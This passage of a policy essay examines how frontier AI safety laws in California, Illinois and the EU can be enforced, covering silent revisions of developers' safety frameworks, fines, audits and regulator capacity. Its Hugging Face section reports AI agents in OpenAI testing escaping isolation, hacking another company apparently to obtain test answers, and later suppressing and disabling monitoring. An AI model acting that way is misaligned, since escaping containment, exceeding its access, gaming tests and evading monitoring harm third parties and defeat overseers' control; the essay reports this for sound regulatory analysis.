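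Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a developer can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed. A vague plan lowers the floor further. If the invented developer promised "appropriate testing" before each launch, an investigator would struggle to show that it had tested too little. If it instead promised to complete 12 named tests at least ten working days before launch, she could check the log to see whether it had done so.

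### Changing the promise

Developers can also rewrite their own rules when they find them inconvenient. OpenAI may have only clarified the clause's existing meaning in its safety report. If it instead narrowed the clause, it in effect modified its framework. SB 53 requires developers to announce and justify any material modification, but it doesn't define what counts as one.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this rewriting the public can follow. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the safety frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The Midas Project already logged edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, but nobody had measured what share of the changes companies disclose.

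Zhu broke each framework into separate commitments and traced each one into the next version. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer must disclose, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then looked for the change in the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu classed the change as announced if a reader could learn from the account that this commitment had changed and in which direction, as partially announced if the account named the commitment or its general class without the direction or substance of the change, and as silent if the account gave less than that.

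Suppose a developer drops its promise to retest its models every month after launch. Writing "we no longer retest monthly" in the changelog would disclose the change, but writing "we have updated our testing commitments" would disclose only that something about the commitments had changed.

Seven of the 12 developers had at least two labelled versions to compare. Zhu traced 12 revisions, and the developers gave accounts of eight. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The developers announced 140 of them, partially announced 134 and did not announce the other 118. A reader who relied on the developers' accounts would therefore have missed 30 per cent of the changes completely. Under what Zhu calls the strict standard, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, the share is 64 per cent.

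| Revision | Developer's account | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Itemised | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
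| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | Itemised | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions to June 2026 | None | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account to compare |

Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure excludes the 173 commitments developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, about 48 per cent of all material changes weakened the frameworks. Neither percentage measures how strict the frameworks became overall, because a new promise to publish a summary doesn't make up for a lost promise to hold back a dangerous model.

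Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version of its framework refers only to "historical rates", so outsiders have no number to check, yet the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The next version of its framework replaced that promise with an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 changelog items mentioned the change.

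Under the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu considered two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for how specialisation prevents anyone from seeing all of an organisation's deviations at once. It could explain why the people who write changelogs miss many changes, but not why they miss weakenings more often. The second, decoupling, fits better, since an organisation that keeps up a policy for outsiders has reason to publicise what it adds and say little about what it loosens. Zhu suggests that the changelog writers may be keener on their new safeguards, and doesn't infer that anyone hid anything.

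The measurements depend heavily on one person's judgement. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. The other coders were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partially announced, so the 64 per cent figure is approximate. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, the strict rate was a few points lower and most changes were still coded as weakenings. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the 64 per cent figure to 49 per cent.

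SB 53's duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Under SB 53, developers must explain why they changed a framework, but they need not list every change. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to describe in a changelog how and why their frameworks changed, and Zhu argues that a general description would satisfy this too.

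xAI's revision between December 2025 and June 2026 may raise a simpler legal question. Zhu found 44 material changes in it and no account of them. If xAI is a large frontier developer, the document is the framework it must keep under SB 53, and the changes amount to a material modification, the company owed the public a justification. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and xAI may have published a justification somewhere that Zhu did not find. The Attorney General could settle that without seeing inside the company, by asking xAI where the justification is.

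The investigator from the first section, who needed every version of a framework and its date, would now have most of them. But developers replaced nine files without changing the web address or version label, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Two people could therefore disagree about what a company had promised because they held different documents with the same name.

### A change announced in the open

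In February 2026, Anthropic openly announced its largest revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had first adopted voluntarily. It explained at length why version 3.0 loosened promises it had made unilaterally. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

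If three developers are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, none of them will pause, even though each is complying fully with its framework. The case for this condition is that a company that stops alone falls behind rivals who may be less careful, and the world gets the dangerous model anyway.

Even this announcement left a lot out. Zhu found 86 material changes in the revision, of which Anthropic's account fully disclosed 28, partially disclosed 31 and omitted 27. It did not identify the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines, copies with every edit marked, for five other revisions of the policy, but not for this one. The redline for the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, marked all five material changes, while the accompanying written accounts missed two.

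Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy may not have changed what California can enforce. The company also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, whose promise to justify updates follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. If that framework is the document that binds Anthropic in California, the company could loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its legal duties. The rewrite also moved some commitments on security audits into a compliance document, which could have made them more binding. But outsiders can't fully check the compliance framework's history. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal where it published them.

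### Grading what companies promise

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Zhu considers this the most thorough assessment so far. The assessment excluded the reports that developers publish with individual models, which describe what a company did for a particular release. A high score therefore shows that a company has promised a lot, but not that it keeps its promises.

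Ranking companies by compliance could even reverse the order the grades give. Suppose one developer makes 40 precise promises and keeps 36, while another makes ten vague ones and keeps them all. The first would probably get a better grade and may well be safer, but it could owe up to $4 million under SB 53 for breaking its framework four times, while the second would owe nothing. A company that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to promise less, unless customers, investors or its own staff reward it for promising more. Grades like these can partly offset that incentive by making a thin framework embarrassing.

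### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious evidence about a developer's practice came from an accident in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models, AI agents running on them left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint California later filed, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that the intrusion appeared to be an attempt to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

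Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI. OpenAI says it learned only then, days later, that it had lost control of its agents. It later admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

OpenAI made this admission itself, so it is stronger evidence of a gap in safety practice than anything in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. It doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke its framework, because the company may not have promised every precaution its researchers consider important. It also doesn't show that safety practices eroded, because OpenAI may never have introduced the monitoring its researchers wanted.

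SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack as a critical safety incident. Hugging Face described access to data, not death or injury. A state lawyer might argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but would also have to show that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk.

On 24 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI published a report acknowledging that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

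### California sues under older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. Pennsylvania's attorney general also joined a coalition demanding answers from the company (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November.

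The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. One is the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other concerns public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53.

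The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, because a plaintiff can usually call a practice "unlawful" under that law if it violates another statute. Bonta alleges in the introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of the duty in SB 53, but he doesn't say there whether those policies include the published framework. Press accounts of the suit describe only unfair competition and public nuisance claims, so it isn't established that California accuses OpenAI of violating SB 53.

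The two sides agree on some of the facts and disagree about their significance.

| Matter | OpenAI's position | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them | The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment |
| Monitoring | It didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important | It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped |
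| Openness with the public | It has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack | It misled the public about its safeguards and disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control |
| Openness with the state | It has engaged constructively and will continue to | It answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages |

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and a company that looks harder for such incidents will find more. If the numbers are right, though, the public knew of only about a third of the incidents. SB 53 would not necessarily have revealed the rest, since many may fall outside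 its definition of a critical safety incident and the law exempts incident reports from public records requests.

Bonta also alleges that the problems continued after July. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, adding monitoring would not be enough unless OpenAI could also protect it from the agents.

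OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that the company had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, which supports his claim about the industry. The wider problem may bear on whether it is fair to sue only OpenAI, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI told the public its testing was under strict control when it wasn't.

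As of early December, there were no reports of a court ruling on any of this. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter later in the week he sued.

### Why not use the new law?

Bonta hasn't publicly explained his choice of laws, but the older ones have practical advantages. To win under SB 53 for a broken promise, the state would have to show what OpenAI's framework required and that the company didn't do it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that an argument about the framework's wording could last a long time. To show under the older laws that OpenAI misled the public, the state can compare what the company told people about its testing with what happened.

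The older laws also offer different remedies. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both named companies, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted, for example, every customer whom a statement had misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants the court to order changes. Such an order could force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. OpenAI would then have to follow a practice that a judge had approved, rather than one it had written and could revise.

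Other states have also turned to general consumer law. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, accusing it of advertising ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and Altman over similar harms, alleging that they put speed and profit ahead of users' safety. These cases concern harms from everyday use of a product, not the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover.

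These suits should lead a developer to expect a larger penalty for a safety failure that somebody notices. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, and parents can see that a child has been harmed. Nobody outside the invented developer would notice that it had skipped three quarters of its biological tests, so the suits give it much less reason to run them than to prevent failures that outsiders can see.

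The Californian case could produce better evidence of what happens inside a frontier developer than any framework or transparency report. If it goes ahead, state lawyers can demand internal records and question employees under oath. They could establish when researchers first asked for more monitoring, who turned them down and whether the company had previously monitored its agents more closely. If OpenAI settles early, most of those records may never become public.

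## What would keep an AI safety mandate effective for years?

The public learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents because the agents attacked another company, which noticed. If a developer quietly halves its testing, outsiders have no such reason to look. For a law to stay effective for years, someone must be able to detect that kind of decline before it does harm and have the power and money to act on it.

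### Duties that leave evidence

Anyone can check some of the duties in the frontier AI laws within minutes, while others leave almost nothing to check.

| Duty | Evidence it leaves | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The web page | Anyone |
| Explain changes to the framework | Dated copies of each version | Anyone, if someone kept the old copies |
| Run named tests before a release | Time-stamped logs and computing bills | Staff, or an auditor with access |
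| Report critical safety incidents | The report, and any damage outside the company | Officials, once they learn of the incident |
| Judge whether a model's risks are acceptable | A memo giving reasons | Experts, who may disagree |
| Assess the risks of using models inside the company | A confidential summary | The state agency that receives it |

Internal use of models is a large gap in oversight. A developer can run a new model internally for months before releasing it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required risk assessments for internal use to be public. Amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature, and the Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries instead. Outsiders can't tell whether those summaries contain any real analysis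 or become less thorough from year to year.

Legislators could make some hidden work easier to check without publishing anything dangerous. For example, a developer could write its test plan before testing starts and send the state a hash of the file, which is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the contents. Nobody could read the plan from the hash, but changing one word of the plan would produce a different hash. An auditor who asked for the plan two years later could recalculate the hash to check whether the company had substituted a shorter plan. She would still need the test logs to check whether the company followed the plan, because the hash proves only that the plan existed when the company sent it. Hashes of safety frameworks would also expose undisclosed replacements like those Zhu found.

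Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims about models easier to verify, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. A researcher could then write a program to track whether a company's list of tests shrinks from one release to the next.

But people tend to put their effort where others can see it, as Telle suspected Norwegian firms did. If officials judged the hypothetical developer by how many tests it logged, it could run 200 easy ones and drop a three-week exercise in which experts try to misuse the model.

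A law can require a named manager to record, before each release, what evidence she relied on and what result would have made her stop it, even though no law can prescribe the right judgement about risk. An auditor could compare these records across several years of releases, and would have to go back to the earliest one, because at NASA each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

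### A penalty larger than the saving

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million, mostly by delaying a launch, and the developer's annual turnover is $20 billion. The European Union's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million, so the expected fine would exceed the cost of the safeguard only if the chance of punishment were above 8.3 per cent (50/600). California caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so the developer would save $49 million by skipping the safeguard even if it were certain to be punished.

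| Fine | Amount | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum | $600 million | 8.3% |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $60 million | 83% |
| New York's original cap for repeat violations | $30 million | No chance is high enough |
| Current cap for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| California's cap for one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |

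Even New York's original caps would not have deterred this developer if a court had counted only one violation. For the fines to match the saving, a California court would have to find 50 violations and impose the maximum for each. An Illinois court would have to find 18, because the cap there rises from $1 million to $3 million after the first violation.

A fine capped at $1 million can still deter companies from neglecting cheap duties. If a transparency report costs $50,000 to write, a 5 per cent chance of the full fine is enough to make writing it worthwhile. A company that cared only about fines would therefore comply only on paper, publishing its reports on time but skipping the expensive safeguards they describe.

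A fine set as a percentage of turnover solves this problem only if the regulator is willing to impose it. The company will fight a $600 million fine for years, and officials will want to be very sure of their case before they impose one. Suppose they would impose a $60 million fine for half of all violations but a $600 million fine for only one in 20. The expected penalty per violation is $30 million either way. Such reluctance can leave a power entirely unused, as with the FDA's power to fine clinical trial sponsors.

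A fine can affect many more companies than the one that pays it. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that one additional fine for water pollution cut the violation rate across a US state by about two thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant, apparently because the fine changed what they all expected of the regulator. An additional fine also improved compliance substantially more than an additional inspection.

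These results cover only the year after a fine, and the learning model predicts that the effect would fade if no more fines followed. They still suggest that a regulator should fine a developer early, over a violation it can prove, rather than wait for a perfect case. Frontier developers are few, so all of them would hear about the fine.

### Warnings first, with something worse in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator begin with persuasion and get tougher only when a firm fails to respond, moving to warning letters, then fines, and finally measures that can close the business, such as taking away its licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. They drew this as a pyramid because they expected regulators to settle most cases at the bottom, through persuasion.

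The approach suits a regulator that doesn't know why a firm broke a rule. A company that misread the law may need only an explanation, and an immediate heavy fine could make it stop cooperating. A company that broke the rule to save money won't change until it expects a penalty. The regulator can learn which kind it is dealing with by sending a warning and seeing how the company responds.

The EU's AI Act allows something like this. The European Commission can ask a provider for documents, evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate, request a fix, and eventually have the model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. California's SB 53 provides only for a lawsuit seeking a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state's Attorney General can send warning letters, but a company that ignores them risks only that penalty under the act. Any order to change its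 practices would have to be based on other laws.

Regulators can also get stuck at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, as New York City's consumer department and the FDA did. Shimshack and Ward found that nonmonetary sanctions had no detectable effect on plants' compliance. The FDA's formal letters got some companies to report, but the threat of fines behind them will lose force if the agency never fines anyone.

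Starting gently is also harder to defend when the first violation could cause a disaster. A regulator can safely respond to a late report with a polite letter. If a company released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, officials would want the power to halt the release that day.

To stop officials being too lenient, a legislature could set a deadline for escalating enforcement. For example, it could require the agency to fine a company, or publish its reasons for not doing so, within 90 days of an unanswered warning. Fixing the punishment for each violation in advance would also limit leniency, but regulators could then no longer adjust punishments to the facility. Kang and Silveira studied facilities that discharge pollution and estimated that losing this discretion would raise enforcement costs and reduce compliance among the facilities whose violations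 did the most harm.

### Choosing whom to inspect

More inspections don't necessarily produce much more compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, where the researchers had earlier tested a new way of paying auditors. This time they paid for extra inspections and didn't let the regulator choose where to carry them out.

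In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 high-polluting plants to more frequent inspections and left the other 479 for comparison, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year on average. This more than doubled the rate of inspection, but compliance rose only slightly.

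Duflo and colleagues concluded that the extra inspections had mostly gone to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. The extra inspections, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. When the researchers used the data to simulate other policies, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on their model of how the regulator behaves, but they measured the weak effect of the extra visits directly in the experiment.

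American inspections seem to have achieved more. Hanna and Oliva (2010) found in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* that plants cut their emissions by an average of 15 per cent after a Clean Air Act inspection. The cuts were larger in industries where reducing emissions is cheap, as deterrence theory predicts. The finding is compatible with the Indian one because these were the agencies' ordinary inspections, not randomly assigned extras. That also makes it weaker evidence of cause, since a plant inspected because of an unusually bad spell might have improved anyway.

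An AI regulator could visit every frontier developer, but it couldn't examine everything they do. Suppose the developers make 60 releases a year and the regulator can examine six thoroughly. If it picks at random, each release has a 10 per cent chance of examination. With the EU's maximum fine, that chance is just enough to deter a developer from skipping the $50 million safeguard, provided the examination always finds the violation and the Commission always imposes the full amount. The regulator could improve on random selection by starting with releases that followed unusually short testing, a recent change to the framework or a complaint from an employee.

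Companies would eventually learn which signs attract attention and avoid showing them. Officials free to choose which releases to examine could also spare a company they liked. If the regulator picked two of the six releases at random, any release could be examined, and over several years the random picks would show how common violations were. Targeting also needs good information. Duflo and colleagues found that even Gujarat's experienced regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

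### An audit every year

Illinois will require an annual outside audit of each large frontier developer. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor must examine whether the company complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a significant change from self-reported compliance and compares it to the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

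The act also limits who may do the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. In the version the state Senate passed, available from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat.

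The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may make her read them on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. She must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and explain how she reached her conclusions. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can also request the report, but the bill entitles them only to a redacted version.

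In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power warned that audits can become rituals. Checking the work itself is slow and takes expertise, so auditors often check the organisation's system for checking its own work. The organisation learns to produce the records these audits require. Outsiders are then reassured by a clean report, though they learn little from it about the work.

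The Illinois audit could easily become a review of paperwork. The report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff with enough power to run them. An auditor could conclude that the controls were sound from an organisation chart, a written policy and a year of signed minutes. NASA would probably have passed such an audit in 1985. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed its framework, but doesn't have to assess whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A developer that promised only "appropriate testing" could therefore get a clean report every year.

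Power's warning is a reason to specify what auditors must do, not to give up on audits. In Gujarat, engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. An AI auditor could similarly rerun a small random sample of the developer's tests and compare the results with the published ones. The Illinois bill instead requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these may exist yet for frontier AI. An early draft of SB 53 delayed its audits until 2030 to give AI auditing, which a California Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry", time to grow. Illinois's audits start two years earlier.

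If the auditors do their work well, their reports could provide the evidence of erosion that California's official reporting won't. A reader could track one company's deviations from year to year, as long as successive auditors used the same method and the company didn't redact the details.

A developer might also refuse the audit altogether. If an audit cost $2 million including staff time, the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would be only half as much. But the missing report would be easy to notice, and the fine for skipping the next audit could reach $3 million.

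California has regulated AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. Senate Bill 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the act covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors, remove them from the register or refer them to the Attorney General.

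A register could deter false reports, because an auditor who signs one for a single client could lose the right to work for any client, and that loss may outweigh the fee. But the state has to discover the false report first, and the official summary of the act mentions no programme for repeating auditors' work. The rules on independence also became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final act mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply for one a week after signing the report.

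### Publicity as a punishment

Bad publicity can frighten companies that have never been inspected. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers it had fined $40,000 or more. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cut-off to measure the effect of the press releases. An employer fined $41,000 had probably committed much the same violations as one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. Any difference in how neighbouring companies then behaved was therefore probably due to the press release.

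After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's safety violations, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The effect weakened with distance but extended up to 50 kilometres, and fewer workers were injured or killed. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. A former head of the agency told him that company lawyers said their clients feared a press release more than the fine.

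Publicity seems to have worked mainly through employees. Johnson found signs that employers improved safety to avoid costly reactions from their workers. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) reported larger effects where local newspapers were strong, and much larger ones where more workers belonged to unions. People need to hear about a violation and have some way to penalize the company for it.

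Frontier developers may be similarly vulnerable, because they compete for engineers who could easily find work elsewhere. But the size of the effect would probably be different. A small manufacturer may appear in the local paper once in ten years, whereas the press writes about the largest AI companies every day, and their rivals would hear about a fine without a press release. Publicity also depends on monitoring. OSHA had inspected the workplaces it named, but no agency inspects testing at Californian developers.

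Naming a company can also be unfair. In August 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* (2026) named a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer and reported $496,000 in fines that the agency had only proposed. If the manufacturer successfully contests the fines, fewer people may hear about that than heard about the proposal. An AI regulator would often face this problem if many disputes turned out to be about ambiguous wording, as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex did.

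Officials can also stop publicity without changing any law. OSHA issued no press releases for about a month after President Trump first took office in January 2017. A Labor Department official called this "a pause", according to an article on trade magazine ISHN's website. The first release after the pause celebrated a safety partnership with an Ohio construction group, according to ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*. In February 2025, Humber (2025) reported in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* that the agency had gone silent again, with nothing new on its website since 16 January. By the summer of 2026, OSHA was again issuing releases that named violators. During the gaps, employers had the same duties but less reason to fear bad publicity.

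Illinois's audit rule is better protected against such a pause because the developer itself must publish the report. A new governor or agency head who wanted to stop publication would have to persuade the legislature to change the law. However, only the Attorney General can sue a company that publishes nothing, and he could choose not to. The weak point is that the developer controls redactions and could remove embarrassing pages as trade secrets. The bill requires it to describe and justify each redaction, but not to get independent approval for it.

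### Staff and money

OSHA also shows that a regulator's capacity can shrink while its duties stay the same. *OSHA Enforcement Trends and Capacity Under the Trump Administration* (2026) found that the agency had fewer staff and carried out fewer complex inspections between 2017 and 2021 than under the two previous presidents. In 2025 OSHA made 20 per cent fewer inspections and issued 42 per cent fewer fines for severe violations, according to data released by six Democratic senators (Insurance Journal, *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines*, 2026).

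Together, those figures mean that fines for severe violations fell by about 28 per cent per inspection. Workplaces may have become safer, or inspectors may have become more lenient or had less time for difficult cases. The fall in complex inspections under the first Trump administration is a warning for AI, because every inspection of a frontier model would be complex. An understaffed agency can keep its inspection count up by doing easier ones, so legislators should judge whether it is coping by how many thorough examinations it completed.

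An analysis published by the California Legislature describes the reports and recommendations that SB 53 requires from state agencies, but the law does not require those agencies to inspect developers. More staff would therefore process incident reports faster but would not uncover many skipped tests. The Attorney General can use subpoenas once he suspects something, as he did with OpenAI, but his lawyers must also handle the state's other litigation.

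The EU's AI Office has a clearer job, because the Commission can evaluate models itself. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, so it doesn't have to employ every specialist it needs. A scientific panel can alert it to possible systemic risks. But someone at the office still has to decide which model to examine, understand the experts' findings and defend the decision in court. The office must also get companies to complete basic paperwork, including the training-data summaries that more than 30 companies had not published.

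Illinois has tried to protect its agency's funding from the legislature's yearly budget decisions. Under the bill, each large frontier developer pays a share of what the agency expects to spend administering the act, plus any shortfall from earlier years. New York City, by contrast, gave its consumer department no new resources for the hiring law. California will charge AI auditors a registration fee, but the agency can spend the money only when the legislature releases it, so a future legislature could withhold the register's funding without repealing it.

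An agency that depends on fees from a few companies might worry about upsetting them. The Illinois arrangement limits this risk, because a developer can't lawfully withhold its share to punish the agency for a fine. The developer could still complain to legislators about the cost, and a cautious agency might keep its estimates low to avoid that.

Thorough checking need not be expensive by the industry's standards. Suppose examining one release takes three people four weeks. Examining all 60 releases in the earlier example would take 720 person-weeks a year, or 16 people working 45 weeks each. At $400,000 per person, including overheads, that would cost $6.4 million a year. If six developers split the cost equally, each would pay about $1.1 million, roughly 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law could cover. Hiring the 16 people would probably be harder than paying them,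 because the developers want the same specialists and can offer them shares. Illinois's fee couldn't pay for them yet, because it covers only the cost of administering the act, and the act leaves the examining to auditors the developers choose.
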